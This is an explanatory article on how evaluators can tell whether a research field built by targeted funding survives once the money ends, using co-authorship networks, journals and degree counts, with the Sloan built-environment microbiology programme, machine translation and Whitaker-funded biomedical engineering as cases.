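# Measuring whether a research field created by targeted funding survived after the funding ended

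## What a field is, and what it means for one to survive its funding

Targeted funding is money for work on a subject the funder has chosen, unlike grants for which researchers may propose any subject. Governments and private foundations sometimes use it to create a research field. For a limited time, they pay for laboratories, fellowships and meetings on a subject that few people worked on before, hoping that the work will continue after the funding ends. The programme that first made the field grow is called its founding programme, and the body that paid for it is called the founding funder. To judge whether the field continued, evaluators look mainly at publications, careers and budgets.

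Even after a productive programme, it can be unclear whether a field has formed. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American funder, spent about $51 million on the microbiology of buildings, and by the end of 2017 its grantees had published hundreds of works. Yet Hicks, Coil and colleagues (2019) began *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding* by acknowledging that nobody knew how far the money had produced a research community. One would expect that much output whether a community had formed or a few hundred researchers had taken the grants, written up their results and gone back to their earlier work.

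### What makes a field

A research field consists of shared questions, the people who work on them, the institutions that keep those people together (departments, journals, conferences, degree programmes) and a literature whose papers cite one another. Dragotakes and Casadevall (2023), in *Estimating the size of fields in biomedical sciences*, emphasise the people. They describe fields as loosely bounded groups of scientists working on distinct problems, and add that scientists find many of their friends and personal contacts within these groups.

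A field needs more than shared questions. In an extreme example, *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science* estimates that about two million scientists published more than half a million papers on COVID-19 within four years. Most were working far outside their expertise, and by autumn 2020 they included scientists from all 174 fields in a standard classification of science. It would be odd to call them a community. A funder who offers money for a subject can also attract researchers who share questions without forming a community, though on a smaller scale.

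So what has to be added to a subject before a community forms around it? The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat new fields, schools and theory groups as the work of movements that resemble political ones. Their short definition, as the commentary *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) quotes it, is "collective efforts to pursue research programs or projects for thought" against resistance from other scholars. They offer four propositions:

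1. A movement is more likely to emerge when scholars of high standing have complaints about the main tendencies of their discipline.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview with Frickel, lists research funding, employment, rare equipment or data, and prestige among them.
3. It does better the more places it has where members can stay in contact with possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and departments.
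4. Its success depends on members presenting their ideas in ways that speak to the concerns of people already in the discipline.

Targeted funding pays for jobs and meeting places, so a funded field can grow fast. This growth is poor evidence about the field's future, because three-year fellowships and workshops paid for by the funder have end dates. A professor with a permanent post, however, can go on training students in the subject after the grant has run out. On this theory, an evaluator should ask which of the field's posts and recruiting grounds would still exist without the founding funder.

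The theory fits funder-made fields imperfectly. Frickel and Gross assume that a movement starts from a grievance among senior scholars and meets resistance. When a foundation picks the subject, the grievance may be the foundation's alone, and researchers may join without being dissatisfied with their own disciplines. If so, they would have little reason to stay with the subject once the money ended, though this is conjecture. The theory itself rests on case studies. Muehlhauser presents its propositions as a starting point, and the 2014 commentary objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for a set of generalisations about favourable conditions. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he wanted to study how movements rise and decline over long periods, and that publication data might help, but that he had not yet worked out how to identify movements systematically.

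Frickel and Gross assume in their theory that every movement eventually ends. A movement can end because it has succeeded and its members have become an ordinary speciality, so the disappearance of manifestos and special workshops is not by itself evidence that a field failed to survive.

### Four outcomes

A self-sustaining field is one that would keep recruiting, training, publishing and finding pay if its founding funders withdrew. A field has survived when it has gone on doing those things after they did withdraw. What happens afterwards falls roughly into four outcomes:

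- The named field persists on other money. The microbiology of buildings may be a case: Nannini, Krutkin and colleagues (2026), in *Moisture and material shape microbial communities in the built environment*, still listed "indoor microbiology" among their keywords in November 2026, though one paper shows only that the label is in use.
- Older disciplines absorb it. Its methods and people live on inside them while its name and institutions fade, which is roughly what an official committee believed American work on machine translation had done for linguistics by 1966.
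- It persists only because another sponsor took over, as happened to the American military's materials laboratories in 1972.
- It collapses. Its people leave and nobody takes up its methods. Machine translation in the United States came close to this after 1966.

A field can move from one of these outcomes to another, so the verdict depends on the year in which it is assessed. ARPA, the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA, announced its first three contracts for interdisciplinary materials laboratories in 1960 and later added nine more, according to DARPA's *Materials Science*. In 1972 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic science in the United States, took over the laboratories and renamed them. Anyone assessing materials science in 1973 would have concluded that it had moved to a second sponsor. But the laboratories' share of the NSF materials division's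 budget then fell from about 40% at the start to about 20% in 1985, as the division paid for more work by individual researchers and small groups. Meanwhile, universities had opened materials departments, and after the takeover materials science became a field that could compete for ordinary grants.

Machine translation is harder to classify. The Department of Defense, the NSF and the CIA had supported it for about a decade when they set up a committee, ALPAC, to review it. In November 1966 the committee reported that useful machine translation did not exist and was not in prospect, and its report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years (Hutchins, 1996, *ALPAC*). Several American projects had ended before the report, but one at Wayne State University lasted until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975. The German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project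 in 1978. Hutchins (2014) writes of a "virtual end" to the research in the United States for over a decade, while work continued in Canada, France and Germany. A measurement limited to American institutions would have recorded a collapse, although worldwide the collapse was only partial.

The same committee also described something like absorption. It judged that the machine-translation work's effect on linguistics had been by far its most important outcome, and doubted that the revolution then under way there would have gone as far without it. Hutchins remarks that people would certainly dispute this today.

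A funder could reasonably be content for established disciplines to absorb a field. ALPAC's members had agreed that an agency might support such research either because the field was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or because it clearly promised early savings or better performance. They judged machine translation only on its practical promise, so its benefit to linguistics did not save its funding. Had they accepted the intellectual reason, that benefit would have counted as a return on the money. Similarly, a foundation that wants healthier buildings has no particular need for an indoor microbiology journal. If ordinary microbiology departments take up the methods, the work has moved to places that already have posts, students and grants.

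Anyone can say that a vanished field was absorbed into an older discipline, so the claim is credible only when someone can point to the field's people or methods at work there.

### What publication records can tell

Much of the evidence that could separate these outcomes comes from bibliometrics, the counting and mapping of publications using database records of their authors, dates, keywords and references. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways researchers use such records to find a field's boundary. Some use subject labels or the words in the text. Others use citations, because papers linked by citations are probably about related things. Others map co-authorship as a network, with a point for each researcher and a line between any two who have published together. Hicks and colleagues caution that a well-connected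 network has many routes along which ideas could travel, but its shape does not show whether the researchers in it agree on what good work looks like.

The simplest bibliometric measurement, a yearly count of papers on the subject, is not enough to distinguish the four outcomes. The count stays level or grows if the field persists or a new sponsor takes over. It falls if the field collapses, but also if older disciplines absorb the field, because researchers who carry a method into another discipline tend to drop the old keyword, so a search for it misses their papers.

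Paper counts also don't show how many people wrote the papers. Dragotakes and Casadevall give the example of 100 laboratories that each publish one paper a year, which produce the same count as a single laboratory that publishes 100. Their data on *Blastomyces*, a fungus that causes disease in people, include a less extreme case. In 2018, 139 authors published 36 papers on it, and in 2022, 200 authors published 34. The field shrank slightly when measured by papers but grew by more than 40% when measured by authors. Counting authors is only a modest improvement, because the two counts had a correlation of 0.98 across all their fields, and an author count doesn't show who pays the authors or whether they know one another.

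Another of Dragotakes and Casadevall's series shows that the number of papers in a field can stay fairly steady while its funding changes greatly. They matched grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fields by search term. For *Histoplasma*, also a disease-causing fungus, the recorded funding rose from $3.4 million in 1999 to $69.5 million in 2000, stayed above $59 million a year until 2006, and fell to $3.2 million in 2007. The number of papers reflected neither the rise nor the fall; it was 88 in 1999, 81 in 2000, 78 in 2006 and 94 in 2007. Dragotakes and Casadevall suggest that the doubling of the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003 may account for the jump in funding, but a doubling cannot produce a twentyfold rise. It seems likelier that a few very large awards happened to match the search term.

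A field's decline after its funding ends is also hard to interpret, because fields decline for reasons unrelated to any funder. Singh and colleagues measured each field's yearly share of the papers on a large preprint server, where the total doubles about every six years, and found that 66 of the 72 fields they analysed fitted the same curve of rise and decline. This result partly reflects how they chose the fields, since they kept only those with a single peak at least three years from either end of the data. Still, some of the decline after a programme ends might have happened anyway.

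### How the money ends, and when to look

In a clean end, the founding programme stops completely on a known date and its funder does not replace it, so the years before and after can be compared fairly directly. In a partial end, large centres close or budgets shrink, but some grants continue, as has happened with nanotechnology and neuroscience tool-building in the United States. Such cases show how a field copes with less money, but not how it would cope with none, because the remaining researchers may depend on the remaining grants. In a threatened end, the money still flows, but someone with power over it has proposed stopping it, or researchers have good reason to fear that it will stop. Students may then choose other subjects and staff may look for other jobs before any budget changes, so the last funded years are no longer a clean baseline. In some fields, such as AI alignment, the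 founding funders are still paying and have announced no exit, so there is no end to observe and the effects of a withdrawal can only be estimated.

Why the funding ended also matters. ALPAC advised against machine translation because its members thought the research was failing, so the decline that followed could reflect the loss of money, the weakness of the work or the damage done by the verdict itself. Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards an interest in the subject was almost shameful. The materials laboratories lost their military sponsor after Congress restricted the Defense Department's funding of long-term basic research in 1969, a decision that had little to do with materials science. That would have been a better test of whether the field could survive on its own if the NSF had not stepped in to fund the laboratories.

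Any kind of end shows up late in the publication record because of publication lag, the delay between doing research and publishing it. In the Sloan programme, the number of active awards peaked in 2014 and the number of papers in 2016. Hicks and colleagues put the general lag at two to three years. It was longer at the start, with the first awards in 2004 and the first papers from them in 2008. If a programme's last grants run out in December 2020, most of the papers its researchers publish in 2021 and 2022, and many of those from 2023, will report work that the programme paid for. The field would therefore look healthy for two years or more even if all research in it had stopped when the funding did.

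On those figures, evaluators can't learn much about how a field does without its founding funder until they have papers from the fourth year after the funding ended. They also need more than one year of papers, because the output of small fields fluctuates a good deal even when their sponsors stay the same. The *Blastomyces* count went from 34 papers in 2019 to 52 in 2020 and was back at 34 in 2022, so an evaluator who compared only 2019 and 2020 would have reported a boom.

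## Co-authorship: whether researchers keep working together

A paper's author list is a dated public record of who worked with whom, so evaluators can use author lists to map a programme's co-authorship network. If the programme brought its grantees together, chains of co-authors link most of them, whereas grantees who worked in separate groups form small clusters. To learn whether a community outlasted its funding, an evaluator has to map the network again, using papers published well after the money ended, and count how many of the old pairs still write together. Researchers have mostly mapped only the first network, so there is much better evidence on how networks form than on how they last.

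### Building the network

A study of co-authorship starts with choosing the papers. For the Sloan Foundation's programme on the microbiology of buildings, Hicks and colleagues looked for papers that acknowledged Sloan money, searched Google Scholar for others by the grantees, and then wrote to every grantee to ask what was missing or wrong. Asking the grantees almost doubled the list, according to *Sloan-funded MoBE Reference Collection* (2017), a post on the indoor microbiology website microBEnet.

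This is harder after a funder has left, because researchers have no reason to acknowledge its money in later papers. The evaluator then has to find the field's papers by keyword, citation, journal or author. Hicks and colleagues considered two of these methods for finding a comparison group. They judged keyword searches too noisy and too sensitive to the exact words used, and following citations backwards and forwards from the funded papers produced about a million publications.

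Next, the evaluator has to separate authors who share a name and match up the different names used by a single author. Citron and Way (*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, 2018) labelled authors by their full names as printed, which splits anyone who uses a middle initial on only some papers. They then repeated the analysis with only a first initial and surname, which merges different people, and their results held. Merging makes a network look better connected than it is, since two people recorded as one "J. Smith" can link groups that have never worked together. Splitting is probably the worse error in a study of survival, because a researcher who starts to use a different form of her name after the funding ends is counted as one person leaving the field and another entering it.

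In a small field, someone who knows the researchers can work out by hand which names refer to the same person. Larger studies rely on identifiers that databases assign automatically, but these are imperfect. For example, the Sloan-funded authors had 393 distinct names but 438 identifiers.

The evaluator then draws a line, or tie, between every two authors of each paper. A paper with m authors adds m(m − 1)/2 ties, so ten authors produce 45 ties and a hundred produce 4,950. *Structure and Evolution of Indian Physics Co-authorship Networks* (2018) gives high-energy physics as a case where papers with hundreds or thousands of authors distort the whole network. A funded field could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a hundred grantees co-author one closing statement about the state of the field, each gains a tie to the other 99, including people they have hardly spoken to. The evaluator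 can avoid this by leaving out papers with very long author lists or by counting only pairs with two or more joint papers.

The evaluator's last choice before computing anything is the time window. A cumulative network contains every tie since the start of the data, while a moving window includes only ties from papers published within a fixed number of years, and the evaluator recalculates the network as the window moves forward. Short windows respond faster to changes in collaboration but are noisier, because a pair who publish together every four years will keep dropping out of a three-year window.

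### The measures

Five measures do most of the work:

- **Giant component coverage** is the share of authors who belong to the giant component, the largest set of researchers whom chains of co-authors link to one another.
- **Density** is the share of all possible pairs who have published together. With N authors there are N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs.
- **Transitivity** is the share of cases in which two people who have both published with a third have also published with each other.
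- **Diameter** is the number of steps between the two authors who are farthest apart, going by the shortest route. Some researchers use the word for the average distance instead.
- **The densification exponent** is the power a in the formula ties = c × authors^a, where c is a constant. If a is 1, the number of ties per author stays the same as the field grows. If it is above 1, the number rises.

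Suppose a field grows from 100 authors with 150 ties to 1,000 authors with 3,000 ties. Authors have increased tenfold and ties twentyfold, so a is about 1.3, since 10^1.3 is about 20. The average author now has six co-authors instead of three, but density has fallen from 3% to 0.6% because the number of possible pairs has grown about a hundredfold. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, point out that density falls in every successful field as it grows. Comparing the density of a small network with that of a large one therefore favours the small one.

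Transitivity is also easy to misread. Five researchers who write one paper together have all published with one another, so their transitivity is 100%. A network of fifty such papers with no author in common also has a transitivity of 100%, though its largest component holds only 2% of the authors.

### How a field becomes connected

In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) followed eight fields from their beginnings: superstring theory, cosmic strings, cosmological inflation, carbon nanotubes, quantum computing, prion diseases, H5N1 bird flu and cold fusion. The successful fields began as small, separate groups of co-authors. Over a fairly short period, these groups joined into one giant component, a connected network that included most of the field's authors.

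Physicists call a similar change percolation. If you keep adding links between scattered points, the clusters stay small until the average number of links per point passes a threshold, and then most of them merge into one. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) omits cold fusion from the sample and adds nanotechnology and sustainability science. All nine of these fields made the transition when the average author had between about 1.7 and 4 co-authors. The number of authors in the field at that point varied widely, from 18 for bird flu to 1,460 for nanotechnology and 6,285 for sustainability science.

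Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place at around room temperature, was the exception in the earlier sample. It never formed a giant component, and its densification exponent was 0.99, against 1.05 for bird flu, 1.17 for carbon nanotubes and 1.38 for cosmological inflation. The field was large enough to form one, with 1,637 authors in all, more than eight of the nine fields in the 2015 paper had when they made their transitions. Bettencourt and Kaiser's explanation is that the field never found a solid experimental or conceptual proof of principle, so its researchers had no common techniques or ideas to collaborate on.

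This explanation may be right, but it rests on one failed field. Citron and Way tested the pattern on a much larger sample. They used software to sort 189,000 papers in condensed matter physics into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, and drew a network for each. The transition appeared in many topics, including quantum computing and magnetic materials. However, the network for transport measurements reached only a loose, tree-like stage, and the one for the mechanical properties of materials never formed a giant component, though nobody considers that a pathological subject. The topic may be a label for work that many separate groups do for different reasons.

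Researchers can also share a literature without forming a connected co-authorship network. *A review on the use of complex networks in science education research* (2026) covers a small speciality with 204 authors in 52 separate components, the largest of which holds 30 people, or 15%. Their papers still draw on a partly shared set of earlier works. A connected network also need not be a single field. Bettencourt and Kaiser note that large collections of patents and of physics preprints can go through the same transition to a connected network without being one subject. They regard this transition as probably necessary but not sufficient for a scientific breakthrough, and the tests by Citron and Way suggest that it is not strictly necessary for ordinary, useful research topics.

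Bettencourt and Kaiser found that, around the time of the transition, the network of a newly connected field resembles a string of tight groups with a few people linking each group to the next. Such a network has high coverage but is fragile, because the departure of one linking author can cut it in two. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that postdoctoral researchers do much of the linking, since they move between institutions every few years and publish at each. If so, a founding programme that pays for fellowships may be paying for these links. An evaluator could check this by removing the former fellows from the network and seeing whether it stays connected.

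The time a field takes to reach this point also makes a funding programme harder to judge. In *Linking Behavior in the PER Coauthorship Network*, Anderson, Crespi and Sayre (2016) examined physics education research, the study of how people learn physics, from 1981 to 2010. They took papers from the three journals where the field's American researchers published most, and a member of the field separated the authors by hand, which left 760 people. The giant component held 12% of the authors in the network of papers from the 1980s and 1990s. In the network from the 2000s it held 68%, more than the 53% that earlier research had found for sociology. Using a moving five-year window, they dated most of the change to 2004 and 2005.

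The field's co-authorship network took more than twenty years to connect. A funder who had started the field in 1981 and evaluated it after fifteen years, the lifetime of the Sloan programme, would have found almost nothing but disconnected groups. Anderson and colleagues calculated that growth in the number of papers could not alone have produced the change, and they point to researchers' choices of co-authors. The share of papers with more than one author rose from 53% before 1997, when the field held the workshop that grew into its annual conference, to nearly 80% afterwards. For the first fifteen years, fewer than 10% of co-authorship ties joined two people who had published in the field before. Established researchers mostly wrote with newcomers, most of whom never published in the field again. By the late 2000s, about half of the ties joined two established researchers, more than chance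 would produce.

This last measure, the share of ties between established authors, deserves wider use. A programme that keeps paying for new collaborators can produce a busy network in which hardly anybody stays, and this measure would show that before the funding ended.

Some of the jump may be an artefact, though. Two of the three journals were new, launched in 2001 and 2005, and Anderson and colleagues say that both were unusually collaborative in their first few years. A field's new journal brings in papers that would previously have been scattered across outlets outside the sample, which makes existing ties visible. The NSF also increased its funding for the subject in the same period, so a sponsor helped connect the field.

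### The Sloan programme

The study by Hicks and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether a funder can create such a network. The Sloan Foundation began its programme in 2004 because cheap DNA sequencing had transformed the study of microbes in soil, oceans and human bodies, but researchers had hardly used it to study those in buildings. The foundation wanted microbiologists to work with architects and building engineers. It awarded $51 million over fifteen years in grants of between $3,500 and $2.5 million, half of them for $125,000 or less.

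Hicks and colleagues found 327 publications from the programme up to the end of 2017 and analysed the 307 that had standard identifiers. They counted researchers as funded if they had written at least two of these papers, or had written one and were among the most prolific authors in the journals that published the funded papers. To build a comparison group, they excluded the very large general journals from that set, leaving 97, and picked the 1,000 most prolific authors in those journals who had not written a Sloan-funded paper. Matching these names to database identifiers and dropping those with no ties left 698 comparison authors. They then downloaded up to 200 papers by each person in both groups, going back to 1999, and built a cumulative network for each group year by year.

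Both networks became more connected, and the funded one did so faster and further. By the end it had fewer than 5 separate components, while the comparison network had levelled off at 15 to 20. The two networks had similar diameters until about 2010, after which the funded network's was smaller. The comparison network's diameter stayed above 10. Transitivity among the funded authors reached nearly 90% in 2012 and remained high, while in the comparison group it had dropped to around 50% by 2018. Density was about 10% in the funded network and never above roughly 2.5% in the other. Coverage approached 100% in both. Allowing for publication lag, Hicks and colleagues concluded that the community had come together around 2008 to 2010.

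They checked whether errors in the data could explain the differences by randomly rewiring 5% of the ties, a hundred times for each network and year. They also repeated the analysis with only authors who had at least 50 papers, in case the comparison group looked sparse because it lacked students and postdocs. The differences remained in both checks.

The fourfold gap in density exaggerates how much more the funded researchers collaborated. Hicks and colleagues treat density as independent of a network's size, but a larger network has many more possible pairs, as the example above showed. With about 400 authors, a density of 10% means that each author had about 40 co-authors within the group on average. With 698 authors, 2.5% means about 17. The funded researchers still had more than twice as many collaborators.

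A more serious problem is that the two groups were selected differently. The funded researchers qualified by having written papers together, or at least for the same programme, while the comparison authors qualified by having published a lot in certain journals and need never have met. The funded group would probably be better connected even if Sloan had merely paid for several hundred papers with long author lists. The selection also explains some of the increase over time, since the first funded papers came out in 2008 and the ties in them could not appear earlier. A fairer comparison would take a similar number of papers from another programme, one that was not meant to build a community, and measure the ties among their authors. Hicks and colleagues did find some people who clearly did not belong in their comparison group, including journalists who wrote news stories for the journals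 and a few neuroscientists.

The analysis also included ties from papers on any subject, so two grantees who had written together about soil bacteria would count as connected. Only 286 of its 85,306 papers were Sloan-funded, and Hicks and colleagues had no data on who had paid for the others. Including every paper is reasonable for judging whether ideas could pass between researchers, but it is weak evidence that they were collaborating on buildings. Hicks and colleagues also found no reliable way to sort researchers by discipline, so they could not measure how many of the new ties joined a microbiologist to a building scientist, as the programme intended. In microBEnet's *Network analysis of the Sloan-funded MoBE program publications*, David Coil, one of the paper's authors, wrote that they saw many more such collaborations, but this was an impression. The authors also had some stake in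 the answer because their university, the University of California, Davis, had received seven of the programme's awards.

The study makes it fairly likely that Sloan's grantees became one connected group, but it can't show whether they stayed connected. The data stop in 2018, when the programme was winding down and most of the published papers reported work from the funded years. Hicks and colleagues also used cumulative networks, partly to smooth over the incomplete data for 2018, so two researchers who wrote one paper together in 2009 and never collaborated again would still count as connected in 2018.

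### From formation to survival

In a hypothetical field, 12 authors have 20 co-authorship ties among them when the funding ends, and chains of co-authors connect all 12. In the later period the evaluator examines, four of the authors repeat three of those ties. The other eight publish nothing more on the subject, and nobody new joins.

| | When funding ended | Later, cumulative network | Later, three-year window, active authors only | Later, three-year window, all 12 original authors |
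|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties counted | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Authors in the giant component | 12 of 12 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Density | 30% | 30% | 50% | 5% |

The cumulative network is the same as when the funding ended, and it would be the same if all 12 researchers had retired. A three-year window shows that only four are still active, but the usual measures still look healthy if the evaluator calculates them for those four alone. Coverage is still 100%, and density has risen from 30% to 50% because members of a small group are more likely to have worked with one another. By the standards that Hicks and colleagues applied, the field would seem to have consolidated even though it had lost two-thirds of its people.

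To avoid this, the evaluator should fix the list of authors when the funding ends and keep all of them in the denominator, even those who have stopped publishing. Coverage then falls to 33%. The evaluator should also calculate tie survival, the share of co-author pairs from the funded years who publish together again afterwards. Here it is 3 of 20 pairs, or 15%.

Whether 15% is bad depends on how often scientists repeat collaborations anyway, and they seldom do. In *Quantifying the impact of weak, strong, and super ties in scientific careers*, Petersen (2015) examined more than 166,000 collaboration records from the careers of 473 biologists and physicists. Between 60% and 80% of their collaborations began and ended within a single calendar year. Those that produced further papers typically lasted four to six years, about as long as a doctorate or an early-career post, and around 1% lasted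 fifteen to twenty years or more.

On these figures, at most 40% of a typical scientist's co-authors publish with them again in a later year, and some of those repeat papers would fall within the funded period. It might therefore be quite ordinary for 15% of co-author pairs to publish together after the funding ends. Petersen studied productive scientists, with at least 46 papers each, so the rate may differ for people who spent only a few years in a field.

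The best baseline would come from the field itself. An evaluator could take the pairs who published together in, for example, the programme's sixth to eighth years and calculate the share who did so again three or four years later, while the funding continued. If that share was 20% then and 15% after the funding ended, the withdrawal had little effect on whether pairs kept publishing together, whereas a drop from 50% to 15% would suggest a large effect. A comparison group could provide the same kind of baseline, as long as the evaluator applies the same time windows to both groups.

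*Interpretable Link Prediction in AI-Driven Cancer Research* (2025) looked at which pairs of co-authors kept publishing together in a field that mixes computing and medicine. Pairs were more likely to continue if they came from similar disciplines, had written more papers together, or had more co-authors in common. So the ties that founders of interdisciplinary fields most want, such as those between microbiologists and engineers, would tend to lapse first. If half of a field's pairs survive but all of them are microbiologists writing with other microbiologists, the overall survival rate won't show that the field has split back into separate disciplines. Evaluators should therefore calculate tie survival separately for pairs from different disciplines, which requires the classification that Hicks and colleagues could not make.

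The fixed list also leaves out newcomers. Nobody new joined in the invented case, but in a healthy field newcomers replace those who leave, and a field could be thriving even if all its original authors had retired. An evaluator therefore needs a second network of everyone active in the window, and should note how many newcomers have ties to the original group. A field with many newcomers and few surviving ties has passed to new researchers, while one with neither has probably collapsed or dispersed into other subjects.

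### The field after Sloan

The Sloan Foundation's stated strategy was to build a research community "that will endure beyond the program's timeline" and to attract dedicated money from federal agencies. The programme is now closed. Hicks and colleagues had published their code and their list of papers, but Coil wrote in 2019 that the many papers since 2017 would "have to wait for another look". Without a second co-authorship network, the evidence on whether the community lasted is piecemeal.

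COVID-19 makes co-authorship after the funding ended harder to interpret, because the programme closed at almost exactly the time when the pandemic drew worldwide attention to indoor air. In January 2020 the *Viruses in the Built Environment (VIBE) meeting report* had described viruses as a largely overlooked part of the subject, but within months they were its most urgent part. *Critical Capability Needs for Reduction of Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Indoors* names Sloan's indoor research among the work that had laid the groundwork for dealing with the disease. It puts that research at some 230 projects and nearly $80 million. This total is broader than the microbiology programme and includes chemists, so some researchers may have had other Sloan grants to turn to when that programme ended.

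The pandemic cannot explain all of the later interest. *Microbes in the built environment* (Ciric, 2022) introduced a collection of papers that had opened for submissions in spring 2019. *How the Built Environment Shapes Children's Microbiome*, a review of one part of the subject, found 1 paper from 2010 to 2014, 15 from 2015 to 2019 and 26 from 2020 to 2024. The review credits COVID-19 with speeding up the growth, but its counts rose most steeply before the pandemic, in the years when Sloan's grantees were publishing most. These counts are very small, and the papers could come from any research group.

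The federal money arrived in August 2022, when the NSF awarded $26 million over five years to PreMiEr, a new centre for engineering the microbes of buildings, with the option of a second five years on the same terms, according to the Pratt School of Engineering's *Duke-led Center Seeks to Examine and Engineer the Microbial Communities* (2022). The $26 million is half of what Sloan spent in fifteen years. In a brochure (2026), PreMiEr counts more than 40 research leaders and 200 trainees and scholars. The GES Center at NC State also used the Sloan-era abbreviation "MoBE", for microbiology of the built environment, in the programme of a workshop that PreMiEr's grant paid for.

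It is less clear that the centre's researchers are people Sloan funded. PreMiEr's five universities are all in North Carolina, and none is among the 18 organisations that received three or more Sloan awards. Individual grantees may have moved there or had smaller awards, so this is only weak evidence. But if the centre's researchers are mostly new to the subject, Sloan's grantees could have kept few of their co-authorship ties even though the field has more federal money than ever before. The pandemic may have contributed as much to the award as Sloan did, since the dean of Duke's engineering school presented the centre as a way of avoiding another such calamity. Like Sloan's funding, the centre's current grant has an end date, which Duke University's *NSF Engineering Research Center for Precision Microbiome Engineering (PreMiEr)* gives as 31 August 2027.

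At least one of the older ties has lasted. Karen Dannemiller of Ohio State University and Bridget Hegarty of Case Western Reserve University published together on indoor fungi in 2018, while the programme was running, and published together again in 2024 and April 2026. *Microbiology of the Built Environment* (Dannemiller, Nastasi and colleagues, 2026), which has the same title as Sloan's programme, argues that merely cataloguing the microbes in buildings now brings little benefit, and that researchers should turn to products such as mould tests and sensors that detect pathogens. One pair shows only that a tie could survive. If other researchers follow the paper's advice, later papers may carry keywords from sensors and public health instead of the field's own.

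Something like absorption may have happened at the University of Oregon, one of the programme's larger grantees. The Sloan Foundation paid to set up the university's Biology and the Built Environment Center in 2010, and made its last grant partly to help the centre find a lasting source of income. In March 2018 the university combined the centre with laboratories for building energy and lighting to form the Institute for Health in the Built Environment (Brasuell 2018, *New Institute for Health in the Built Environment Formed*). The institute's recent news is about acoustics, timber housing and growing food in buildings, but a news page is a poor guide to its microbiologists' work, and their papers would be a better one.

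The programme ended around 2019, so papers from 2023 onwards should mostly report work that it did not pay for. Anyone could now check the whole group by using the 438 author identifiers from the original study to find these later papers and count how many of the old pairs still write together, on buildings and on other subjects. Doing the same for the 698 comparison authors would account for only some of the pandemic's effect. The pandemic changed their work too, but because the virus spreads indoors, people who already studied indoor air had more reason than most other scientists to call their old collaborators.

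## Journals, conferences and degree programmes

Journals, conferences and degree programmes are the most visible signs that a field exists, and they are easy to count. But they take years to set up, and once established they can run for a long time on little support. A journal can still come out, and a university can still award a degree, after the researchers who created them have stopped writing papers together.

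To offer a new degree, a university has to approve a curriculum, hire people to teach it and recruit students. An American engineering degree also needs at least one graduate before an outside body can accredit it as meeting professional standards. Once the degree exists, the university has good reasons to keep it, because tenured professors can stay until they retire and each new class brings in fees. Journals are similar, since publishers have contracts to honour and researchers need somewhere to publish. So if a journal or degree still exists ten years after the funding ended, somebody once committed to the field, but it is much less certain that anybody would do so today.

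### What to count

A journal can keep publishing the same number of papers for years while its field declines. Suppose a journal receives 400 manuscripts a year while a programme is running and publishes 100 of them. Five years after the programme ends, it receives only 150 but still publishes 100, because its publisher expects a full volume. The editors now accept two-thirds of submissions instead of a quarter. To notice this, an evaluator has to count submissions, which usually means asking the editors. New journals are no more reliable as evidence of a field's health, since a publisher may launch one mainly to earn fees from authors. This may explain some of the growth in nanotechnology journals.

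If most of a journal's editors depend on the founding funder for their salaries or grants, the journal may lose them when the funding ends. Editors with other support are a better sign that the field has survived, especially any who took over after the funding ended.

The evaluator should count the people who attend a conference without a subsidy from the sponsor. Suppose 300 people come to a meeting and the founding funder pays the travel costs of 180. If attendance falls to 150 after the funder withdraws, the number who come at their own or their employer's expense has risen from 120 to 150, even though total attendance has halved.

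Numbers of graduates and permanent posts are better evidence that a field has survived than the existence of a degree programme, because a university can keep a programme in its catalogue that has few students and no staff of its own. A permanent post is stronger evidence if the university pays for it from its ordinary budget, and stronger still if the university has already replaced a retiring professor with someone in the same subject.

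### Biomedical engineering after the Whitaker Foundation

The Whitaker Foundation funded biomedical engineering, the use of engineering in medicine and biology, and then stopped completely on a date it had chosen long before. It began making grants in 1976 with money from Uncas Whitaker, who had built a large company that made electrical connectors. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence*, the field had trouble getting government grants because the NIH regularly turned down proposals with a lot of engineering in them as the NSF's responsibility, while the NSF thought engineering proposals with a lot of medicine in them belonged at the NIH.

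Bloom (2005) reported in *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* that the foundation's governing committee decided in 1991 to close the foundation in 2006, and that the foundation raised its spending to $70 million a year. By the end it had put more than $700 million into the field. It gave research grants to about 1,500 academics, many of them early in their careers, and paid for graduate fellowships, curricula, 13 buildings and new departments.

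Universities also contributed their own money. The University of Pennsylvania added $42.8 million to a $14 million award, according to Penn Today's *Whitaker Foundation Announces $14 Million Grants To Support Research, Education*. Contributing three times as much as the funder shows more commitment than only accepting a grant, although a university may have planned to spend some of that money anyway.

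Philanthropy Roundtable counts 22 academic departments in the field in the early 1990s and 80 in later years. The Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation* reports that the foundation paid to create departments at 30 universities. If both figures are right, Whitaker money helped create about half of the 58 additional departments.

Counts of accredited undergraduate programmes cover a longer period. The first three counts below come from an article from IEEE EMBS, the biomedical society of the engineers' association IEEE. The last comes from *Fifty Years of Biomedical Engineering Undergraduate Education* (Linsenmeier and Saterbak, 2020).

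| Year | Accredited programmes in the United States | Average added per year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 20 | – |
| 2002 | 33 | 1.3 |
| 2012 | 87 | 5.4 |
| 2020 | 118 | 3.9 |

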